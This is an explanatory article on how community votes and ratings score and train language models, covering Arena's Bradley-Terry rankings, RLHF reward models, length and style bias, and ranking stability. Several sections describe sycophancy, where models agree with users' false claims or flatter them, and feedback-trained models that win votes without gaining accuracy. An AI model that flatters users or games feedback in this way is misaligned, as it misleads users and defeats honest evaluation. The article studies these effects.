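# Community feedback as a measure of language models: reliability, manipulation and sycophancy

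## What is community feedback, and how does it become a score or a reward?

Community feedback means the judgments that a language model's ordinary users, or volunteers, make of its answers. A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model trained further to answer people. Developers use community feedback to compare models and to train them. The comparisons can help a company find out whether a new version of its chatbot is better than the last one, and help other people find out which company's chatbot is best.

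Community feedback comes in three main forms. In a blind vote, a person puts a question to two anonymous models and picks the answer they prefer. Arena, a public website, is the best-known place to do this. A thumbs rating is a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single answer. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of its model to a small share of its live users and compares them with the users who still have the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company evaluates these tests using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all in aggregate. Because usage patterns count, people can take part in an A/B test without giving an opinion.

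Companies also pay people to rate answers. Paid raters work from written instructions, and the company can check their work and replace those who do it badly. There are usually far fewer paid raters than community raters. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the main technical account of the site, lists a well-known set of 338,704 conversations that the AI company Anthropic collected from 143 hired workers. By January 2024 Arena had collected somewhat fewer conversations from about 90,000 people, who had no instructions about what a good answer is.

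Models can also be given tests with known answers, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. These tests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. But the questions can leak into the text that models learn from, and Chiang and colleagues point out that much of what people ask a chatbot has no agreed right answer. A request for a wedding speech is one example. Still, an exam score has a clear meaning, the share of questions the model got right, whereas a vote records only that somebody preferred one answer to another, for reasons they did not have to give.

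### One battle on Arena

Arena started as a research project called Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the launch announcement of 3 May 2023, ranked nine models using 4,700 votes from roughly the first week. The site later became LMArena, and was renamed Arena on 28 January 2026.

Each comparison on the site is called a battle. A visitor types a prompt on any subject, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". Visitors who can't decide can keep talking to both models. They then vote for one of the models, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible don't affect the rankings. The site also discards conversations in which the visitor tried to get a model to reveal its identity,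 for instance by asking its name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) puts these at under 4% of votes.

Chiang and colleagues favour comparisons over marks out of ten because so many voters can't all be held to one marking scheme. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe a voter as having a private threshold for what counts as acceptable. If neither answer reaches it, the voter chooses "both are bad"; otherwise the voter may pick the better one. A vote for A or B is therefore a relative judgment that compares only the two answers on the screen, whereas "both are bad" is an absolute judgment that depends on how demanding the voter is that day. A thumbs-down is absolute in the same way.

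Some votes now come from outside the four-button routine. Arena also lets people chat with a single model, and in March 2026 it began turning 10% of those chats into battles partway through. Votes from these battles have counted towards the ranking since 12 May 2026, but only if the voter chose A or B. Arena found two biases in these votes: voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the chat. Arena now estimates the size of both effects and corrects for them when it computes the scores.

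The site has grown a great deal. On 22 November, its text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). Vicuna-13B, which led the first ranking in 2023, was 393rd. Arena has many other leaderboards, where people vote on images, video and code. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026) that the whole platform had more than 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month.

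### From votes to a score

To turn a heap of wins and losses into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each competitor one number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that A wins a battle between them is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. When the strengths are equal, the chance is one half. As a pulls ahead of b, the chance climbs towards 1 without ever reaching it.

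The site estimates the models' strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the set of strengths that would have made the actual votes most likely. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. A battle gets less weight if the site paired those two models often, so that common pairings don't dominate the result. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, according to Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

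The raw strengths are small, awkward numbers, so Arena stretches them by a factor of 400 and adds 1,000, which makes them look like chess ratings. The company calls the step purely cosmetic. With the strengths expressed in powers of 10 instead of powers of e, the formula for the resulting Arena scores becomes

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the first model's score minus the second's. Take a gap of 100 points. Then 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the higher-scoring model should win about 64% of the time. The sum also runs backwards: if two models met 1,000 times and one of them won 640, a fit to those battles alone would put it 100 points ahead.

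Gaps in leaderboard points are easier to interpret when converted to expected win rates. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. That 7-point gap means Carbon should win 51% of their battles. The model in fifteenth place had 1,493 points, and Carbon should win only about 55% of battles against it.

The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that voters have never compared. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time. Each gap is 100 points, so A is 200 points above C and should beat it about 76% of the time. Arena needs these predictions because its 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs, and voters can't have compared a model that left the site in 2023 with one released in 2026.

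Giving each model a single strength relies on the strong assumption that one number is enough to describe it. If voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A (say, because each is good at a different kind of task), no set of strengths can reproduce that pattern, so the fitted strengths will hide it.

Predictions depend only on the gaps between models' scores, so adding 50 points to every model would change none of them. A score of 1,527 therefore has no meaning on its own. It doesn't measure how often the model's answers are right, or even how often voters found them acceptable. When a voter says both answers were bad, the formula uses only the fact that neither won.

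Before adopting this method, Arena used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more influence. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December progress report by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explains the change. Unlike chess players, most language models stay fixed once released, and Arena has the full record of every battle, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter. The change made the ratings much steadier. LMSYS also warned that companies can alter the models they host without telling anyone, in which case the assumption of fixed strength fails.

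### From comparisons to a reward

The same kind of data, two answers and a choice between them, can also be used to train a model. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text and may well respond to a question with more questions. The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example prompts with good answers, written by people or by existing models, until it behaves like an assistant. Examples alone provide limited information about which of two decent answers people would prefer.

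To turn feedback into a reward, the developer collects comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Having a person judge every answer a model writes during training would be too slow, so the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model is usually a language model modified to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number.

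During training, the reward model scores each of the two answers. The Bradley–Terry curve converts the difference between the scores into a predicted chance that a person would choose the first answer. If the scores are 2 and 1, the prediction is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The developer's software compares this prediction with the person's choice. If the person chose the first answer, the software adjusts the reward model slightly to widen the gap between the scores. If the person chose the second, it adjusts the model in the opposite direction, and by more, because the prediction was further off. After many thousands of these adjustments, the reward model can score answers that no human has read.

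The leaderboard and the reward are based on the same equation, but Arena calculates one number for each model, while a reward model produces one for each answer.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in the comparisons it was trained on.

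The reward model learns to reward whatever helped answers win comparisons, whether that was accuracy, a confident tone or both. The people who compared the answers never had to say which it was, and the procedure has no other way to find out.

Thumbs ratings come one at a time instead of in pairs. To turn them into a reward, a developer can train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up and use that prediction as the reward. In practice, companies combine several signals. OpenAI says its signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the choice and weighting of signals shape the model's final behavior. It added a signal based on thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days in April 2025.

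### What counts as sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people to get something from them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects dictionary definitions to this effect, most of which mention insincerity or self-interest. The paper aims to measure sycophancy in chatbots, where motives are much harder to establish. For language models, it is more useful to define sycophancy by conduct, as agreeing with, flattering or yielding to a user when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else.

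The last part of that definition is essential, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) illustrates this with simple arithmetic. A user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks the model what it thinks. If the model answers 5, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6 and the model had agreed, that would have been genuine agreement, even though the model repeats the user's number in both cases. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that they would not mistake ignorance for deference.

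They then looked for the difference inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction. In the early layers of the models they studied, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. When the researchers strengthened the direction for sycophantic agreement in one model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, it agreed with wrong claims more often, while its agreement with correct claims barely changed. Most of this work used sums and simple facts, which are very different from a conversation about somebody's marriage, although the researchers report that the separation also held in freer, multi-turn conversations. These results are decent evidence that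 sycophancy is more than a general tendency to agree.

Sycophancy is harder to distinguish from helpfulness outside arithmetic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives some cue, such as a belief or a flattering view of themselves. The answer moves towards that cue. The move also compromises honesty or care, for example because the model drops a needed correction. Say a user announces that their business plan is brilliant. A warm reply is sycophantic if it leaves out the plan's lack of customers, but not if it mentions the problem. A model is also not being sycophantic when it changes its answer because the user has produced better evidence.

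That seems the right form for a definition, but it depends mostly on the third condition, which also takes the most judgment to apply. Li and colleagues have so far tried their scheme on only 48 items. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes agreement with false factual claims (a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot confirms it), uncritical agreement with opinions, and the mirroring of emotions, such as stoking a user's anger. The first kind is much easier to check than the other two, because a researcher can look up the answer.

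How often a model agrees with people is a poor measure of sycophancy. A model that agrees with its users 70% of the time may be doing nothing wrong if they are right 70% of the time. A better measure is the rate of inappropriate agreement, meaning how often the model endorses claims it should have corrected or qualified. Even this rate may not show why a model fails. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same sycophancy score can fail for different reasons and need different fixes.

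When a user votes for the answer that took their side, the vote looks the same in the data whether the user was right or wrong. Community feedback rarely includes the information needed to tell which.

### Measuring a model and training one

Votes can be used to measure a model or to train it, and a bias in the votes has different effects in each case. Suppose voters slightly favor confident answers. On a leaderboard, a confident model will score a few points higher than it deserves, but the model won't change. If the same votes are used to build a reward model, training with it will produce a more confident model, and everyone who uses the product will get that model's answers.

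Using feedback to choose between finished versions of a model falls between using it as a score and using it as a reward. If a company builds several candidates and releases the one that users like best, their preferences shape the product even if no votes were used in training.

In practice, the same feedback can be used both to score models and to train them. Arena publishes rankings, but Arena's *How It Works* also tells visitors that the site shares some of their feedback with developers to help them improve their models, and companies that test unreleased models there receive conversation data. OpenAI has used thumbs ratings both to judge a new version in A/B tests and as a reward during training. An error can go unnoticed for longest when feedback has both uses. If a model has learned to produce what users click on, a test that counts their clicks will show an improvement even if the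 answers have become less accurate.

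## Do votes reward correct answers, or length and formatting?

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) tested whether Arena's voters reward accuracy by grading the answers in past battles and checking which ones won. They used 128,317 English-language battles that Arena had made public, from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025.

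The judge, a language model called GLM 5.2, read each prompt and answer and scored the answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy alone, with instructions to ignore length, formatting, tone and helpfulness. A 10 means every checkable claim is right and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim. A 0 or 1 is for answers that are fundamentally wrong or made up. One answer that scored 0 gave the exact time a baseball player comes up to bat in an online video, which the answering model could not watch. An answer that scored 5 gave the right dates for China's college entrance exam in two recent years, but also gave a general rule that contradicted them.

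The raw link between accuracy and winning is fairly weak. When the two answers had different accuracy scores, the higher-scoring one won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. When the scores fell in different bands (0–3, 4–6 and 7–10), the higher one won 64% of the time. In roughly 40% of battles that ended in a win or a tie, both answers had the same score, so judged accuracy can't have decided the vote.

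### What accuracy is worth against length

Those percentages mix accuracy up with whatever tends to come with it. A better model may write more accurate answers and also longer ones with more tables. Fradkin and colleagues therefore fitted a choice model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model that gives a strength to each answer. The strength has three parts:

strength = style + model effect − cost of inaccuracy

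Style covers thirteen features, including length, lists, headers, bold text, tables, emoji and links. The model effect is anything else that voters consistently like or dislike about a particular language model's answers. The penalty for inaccuracy is zero for a score of 10 and grows as the score falls, with the size of each step determined by the votes. The unit is the logit, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in logits into a win rate.

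Accuracy affected votes more than any other attribute, but mostly when one of the answers scored low for accuracy. Given two answers with the same style from the same model, a voter with average tastes picks a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. The same voter picks a 7 over a 3 73% of the time, and almost never picks a 0. If two answers are alike except that one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one wins 60% of the time.

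A flawed answer can have a slight edge over a perfect one if it is longer. One standard deviation of extra length adds 0.39 logits, while a score of 7 subtracts 0.29. This leaves the flawed answer 0.10 ahead, so its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.10)), or about 52%. A score of 3 subtracts 1.3 logits, so an answer with the same extra length is 0.91 behind and wins only about 29% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other scores.

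| Score of the flawed answer | Cost in logits | Win rate against a perfect answer of the same length | Win rate if one standard deviation longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 47% | 56% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 43% | 52% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 32% | 41% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 21% | 29% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5% | 8% |

Length can make up for a minor error but not for a gross one, and it takes a lot of length to do so. The choice model uses the logarithm of length, so a standard deviation is a ratio of lengths. A tenth of the answers had about 81 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a tenth had about 1,700 or more, which implies that one standard deviation is roughly a tripling. Preferring three pages with a small mistake to one perfect page isn't necessarily foolish, since the longer answer may cover more.

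The trade-off is worse on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. The researchers measured this tendency for each prompt. On a prompt one standard deviation above average, the penalty for inaccuracy shrinks to 58% of its usual size, and the value of the extra length rises from 0.39 to 0.55 logits. On such a prompt, the longer answer scored 7 beats the perfect one about 59% of the time, and even the longer answer scored 3 beats it about 45% of the time.

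### How far to trust the judge

These findings all depend on accuracy scores from a language model, GLM 5.2. Fradkin and colleagues checked those scores against a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored both answers in 1,400 battles. The two models put an answer in the same band 81% of the time, but mostly because they agreed about good answers. Of the answers GLM put in the high band, Claude put 91% there too, compared with only 46% for the middle band. That is a problem for the worked example, because the effects of length and error cancel out at a score of about 6, where the models agree least. They also disagreed more often when the prompt or the answers were very long. And the two models may miss the same errors, which only a comparison with human fact-checkers would reveal, and the study doesn't include one.

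Random mistakes by the judge would make voters look less interested in accuracy than they are. For example, if GLM 5.2 gives a correct answer a 7 and voters choose it, they seem to have accepted an error, though the answer had none. Accuracy could therefore matter more to voters than the table indicates. Purely creative prompts had nothing to fact-check, so the judge scored those answers on consistency and whether they followed the instructions, rather than on accuracy.

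The data also include nothing after July 2025, and the researchers say that the latest models are much better than those in the sample. If newer models make fewer gross errors, more battles will be between two answers near the top of the scale, where accuracy has the least effect on votes.

### Errors that people don't notice

A voter who picks the less accurate answer may have missed the error or may not mind it, and the vote is the same either way. Two older studies suggest that people miss many errors.

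In 2024 the researchers who built Arena took a random sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and asked graduate students to judge them again. The students didn't know which model was which, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with tools such as a search engine. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

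Careless votes seem to have narrowed the gap between the two models without changing which came first. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, 81% of the time, while the two students preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. Those rates correspond to a lead of about 250 Arena points among voters and 330 to 370 among the students. But GPT-4-Turbo was so much better that this result is weak evidence that voters can rank today's leading models correctly when a few points separate them.

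*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied paid raters instead of volunteers. One group marked answers for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, refusing a reasonable request or getting facts wrong. Another group gave the same answers an overall mark from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall mark most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

The researchers then gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They counted the errors in a subset of the answers and compared their counts with the raters'. The raters undercounted factual errors overall, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.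 The correlation between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall mark was 0.68, although good answers may simply seem more assertive. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own counts weren't strictly unbiased. Still, the raters' mistake about cautious answers is hard to explain unless tone affected their judgment of the facts.

Arena votes don't show a general preference for confident wording. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that assertive phrasing lowers an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.05 on average and tentative phrasing lowers them by 0.10, both tiny effects. These estimates don't contradict the earlier experiment. If confidence works by hiding errors, errors should lose fewer votes in assertive answers than in tentative ones, but the choice model has no term to measure this difference. Such a term would be worth adding, especially if training can make models better at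 convincing people of false things.

### Taking style out of the score

On Arena's scale, 0.39 logits is about 68 points, twice the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. Without a correction, a company might gain that much by tripling the length of its model's answers. Arena has had a correction since LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control in August 2024. People had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users expected.

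Style control adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

As before, a and b are the models' strengths. Each z is a difference in style, and each g is the weight on that difference. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020), but about 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60). The software estimates the strengths and weights together from the same votes. If long answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the weight on length accounts for that advantage, so it no longer raises the estimated strength of models that write long answers.

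Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists therefore came from a preference for long answers, which often contain them.

The ranking moved as the doubters expected. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini, another small model, fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first. Some of these moves look larger than they are, because five models had shared sixth place and a modest change in score was enough to drop one of them many places.

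Arena has kept adjusting its style control method. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models were more expressive than older ones, and in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* they extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard, after finding that style affected votes differently there. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the correction.

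Style control corrects for length whether the length pads an answer or improves it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better. Style control takes away some of the credit that such an answer deserves. Arena similarly warns about its correction for tone, since a positive tone may go with a good answer. Randomized trials would help, for instance by showing some voters a long version of an answer and others a short one. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

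In the choice model of Fradkin and colleagues, longer answers still win more votes when judged accuracy is held fixed, so length isn't just a stand-in for correctness. It could be a stand-in for completeness. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,038 blind votes from 779 people on data-analysis reports. The voters had supplied the tasks and the data themselves. When they ticked reasons for their choice, the most common was that the report was more complete.

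The researchers also had three language models judge 500 of the same pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the models did on average, and the report with more pages 11.3% more often. The models' explanations put more weight on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. The votes don't show whether the reports with more figures and pages were more useful to the people who had asked for them or just looked more impressive.

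Style control also corrects only for the features its designers chose to measure. If an answer wins votes because it takes the user's side, it keeps that advantage in the corrected score. The method also gives each feature the same weight for all voters, even though voters want different things.

### Whose idea of quality?

Arena's voters are volunteers who chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots and vote there, so their prompts may not be typical of chatbot users in general. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, about a quarter of prompts involved coding and more than a third counted as hard. Slightly more than half of the data was in English, the only language that Fradkin and colleagues studied.

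Tastes vary widely even within this group. For the average voter, a table raises an answer's win rate to 54%, but an estimated 42% of users would prefer the same answer without the table. Emoji help slightly on average, but 46% of users dislike them. A single correction for emoji therefore averages the opposite preferences of two large groups. Users agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers.

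Users also differ in how much they value accuracy. In the main version of the choice model, 16% of them give it no weight, while the user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. This version assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers. A version without that assumption fits the votes equally well, and in it 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A third version, which sorts users into three groups, fits better than either. In it, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average. If this version is right, that last group accounts for about nine-tenths of all the weight on accuracy. The 16% figure therefore suggests that interest in accuracy varies widely, but it isn't a reliable count of users who don't care about it.

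The estimate treats every battle as if a different person had voted in it, so it can't separate lasting differences between users from changes in one user's mood or purpose. Someone who checked a tax calculation carefully and then voted for a poem on a whim would produce much the same votes as two people with fixed and opposite habits.

Fradkin and colleagues simulated users with tastes drawn from their estimates and compared ten language models' answers to 4,916 prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but another model was best for 53% of the simulated users, including Grok 4 for 16%, DeepSeek V3 for 14% and GPT-4.1 for 11%. If the differences in taste do belong to people, a ranking built from everybody's votes would put first a model that is not the best for most of them. Picking the best of the ten answers for each user and prompt had a predicted win rate of 65%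 against always using Gemini, but the models picked averaged 63 points on an index of standard benchmarks, where Gemini scored 70.

People can disagree this much even when they take great care. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked four computer science students to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had guidelines and unlimited time, and they rated qualities such as reasoning, organization and writing style separately. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four students is a very small group, but they had far more time and guidance than an Arena visitor, and the questions probably had no single correct verdict.

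A company that knows a user's tastes can cater to them without making its answers more accurate. Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a few instructions based on each simulated user's strongest style preferences, such as to keep answers short or leave out emoji. Their choice model predicts that the user would prefer the tailored answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time. Links, emoji, tables and length accounted for nearly all of the gain, and links alone for 42%. The choice model credits an answer for a link whether or not the link works, and the researchers warn that some of the added links may not.

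## How stable are rankings built from votes?

Voters have different tastes, so a model's score depends partly on who happens to vote. Arena prints a margin of error beside each score to allow for this. The table gives the top ten for 16–22 November 2026, from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Margin | Votes |
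|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 | ±10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 | ±5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,513 | ±9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,511 | ±6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,506 | ±6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 | ±4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,503 | ±9 | 5,216 |
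| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,503 | ±3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1,503 | ±5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1,501 | ±4 | 64,074 |

The first and tenth models are 26 points apart, so by the conversion formula the leader should win about 54% of battles between them. In early September, IT之家 listed the top ten between 1,507 and 1,492, a gap of 15 points, which would give the leader about 52%.

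Most of the margin is sampling error, which a short calculation roughly reproduces. If a model wins about half its battles, the margin on its win rate after n votes is about 98/√n percentage points. Near even odds, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Arena points, so the margin on the score is roughly 680/√n. This gives ±10 for Carbon's 4,262 votes. Halving a margin takes four times as many votes. Claude Fable 5 had 1,505 points in July, with a margin of ±8 on 7,252 votes, according to IT之家. By late November it had six times as many votes and half the margin, and its score had moved by one point.

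The gap between two models has a larger margin of error than either model's score. For Carbon and Argon, it is about √(10² + 5²), or 11 points, if the two errors are independent. Carbon leads by 7 ± 11 points, so the votes don't establish which model people prefer. Its 21-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is safe because it exceeds the margin of about 12 points. Only 2 points separate seventh place from tenth. To distinguish two models that close, Arena would need roughly 230,000 votes on each, but the most-judged model in the table has 84,188.

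Scores have been much steadier than ranks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 24th with 1,485 points in IT之家's mid-November table. A week later it was 29th with 1,482, and the week after that it was 27th with 1,483. It fell five places after losing three points, which was less than its margin of error of ±8.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fell further, from fifth place with 1,496 points when it entered the ranking at the start of August, as IT之家 reported, to 22nd with 1,480 five weeks later. A model that enters near the top on its first few thousand votes probably owes its position partly to luck, so some decline is normal. By late November Qwen's score had risen to 1,484, but it had dropped to 26th because newer models had entered above it.

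Votes can separate models that differ more. On Arena's leaderboard for front-end development, where models build web pages, first and tenth place were 81 points apart in the same November week, with margins of error from ±8 to ±16. With that gap, the first-place model should beat the tenth about 61% of the time.

### Deleting a handful of votes

A margin of error describes how much a score would vary if Arena drew its votes again at random. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how few of the actual votes somebody would have to delete to change which model ranks first.

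The researchers fit the Bradley–Terry model once and estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two language models, because testing every possible set of votes would take far too long. They delete the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, then refit the Bradley–Terry model to check that the order has changed. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also reverse the order.

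In an early Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, deleting two votes was enough to swap the first- and second-place models, both preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Changing the top model took more deletions on Arena's more specialized leaderboards and on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions on which experts, mostly graduate students, compared models' answers.

| Votes from | Deletions that change first place | Total votes | Share |
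|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, vision | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

Both of the deleted text votes were upsets. In one battle, a GPT-4 preview lost to Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, on a question about packaging Python code. In the other, it lost to StripedHyena, a small model, when a student asked for C++ projects to put on a CV. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers in each battle, and both times it judged that a typical user would have preferred GPT-4's.

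An upset affects a Bradley–Terry fit more than an expected result does, because each vote pulls on a model's strength in proportion to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its strength up by 0.05 units (1 − 0.95) and a loss pulls it down by 0.95 units, so one loss offsets 19 wins.

Even so, two upsets can only reorder models that are nearly tied. When Huang and colleagues removed every battle involving the runner-up, the number of deletions needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. When they removed all the models from second to fifth place, it rose to 63.

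They call the ranking remarkably sensitive even then, because 63 votes are about 0.1% of the total. That percentage exaggerates the problem, since every vote that the method picked out involved at least one of the two models that swapped. The dataset covered 64 models, so an average model took part in only about 1,800 battles, and 63 votes are about 3.5% of those. The share of all votes exaggerates the problem on the current leaderboard too. On a rough calculation, deleting about 90 of Carbon's wins would erase its 7-point lead over Argon. Those 90 votes are 2% of Carbon's total but only 0.001% of the leaderboard's 9.2 million votes.

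Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings are more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. Experts can't be the whole explanation, because when a language model judged the same benchmark, changing the top-ranked model still took 40 deletions out of 2,400 votes. MT-bench also compares only six models, so each has a large share of the votes, and the top two are less likely to be nearly equal than the top two of 64.

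The test finds the worst case, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. When the researchers deleted 1% of the text votes at random (about 575), the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and when they deleted 0.1%, it stayed first in 97. On all the other datasets, deleting 1% at random never changed the leader. The test does not show that anybody tampered with the votes or that the two deleted votes were mistakes. The student may simply have liked the easier projects.

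Letting models share places is an obvious remedy, and Arena has published rankings that do this. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole error range lies above its own. As far as the rounded margins show, this rule would put the first four models in the November table joint first and the other six joint third. This is fairer than giving them ten separate places, but the ranking is still sensitive to a few votes. In the old text data, deleting 29 votes changed which models shared first place. In the search data, deleting only 25 was enough, fewer than for the plain ranking, because a range that only just overlaps another is as easy to shift as a score that is only just ahead.

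### Careless, hostile and arbitrary votes

Deleting votes tests a ranking against missing data, but a public site is more likely to have a problem with bad votes than a shortage of good ones. Zhao and colleagues studied three kinds of bad votes, using almost the same set of early Arena votes. Careless votes come from people who click at random because their answer has no consequences for them. Hostile votes come from people who recognize a particular model and always vote for it. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best on questions that have no agreed answer.

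The researchers simulated careless voting by replacing a share of the votes with random ones, and followed three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed 21st. These moves look like chance, since Llama-2-13B fell two places when only 5% of the votes were random.

Random votes don't favor any model, so their predictable effect is to pull all the scores together. If a model wins 64% of its battles against a rival and a tenth of the votes become coin flips, its win rate becomes 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 50%, or 62.6%. This shrinks a gap of 100 points to about 90 but doesn't change the order. The additional five-place moves come from luck among models with similar scores, so they reflect how crowded the middle of the table is more than how far careless voters distort the scores.

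Hostile votes all push in the same direction. When 10% of votes were hostile, each of the three models rose by at least four places, and Mistral-7B went from 36th to 29th. Collecting more votes reduces random error, but it doesn't remove this bias if the hostile share stays at 10%. The reported margin of error still shrinks, which makes the wrong score look more certain.

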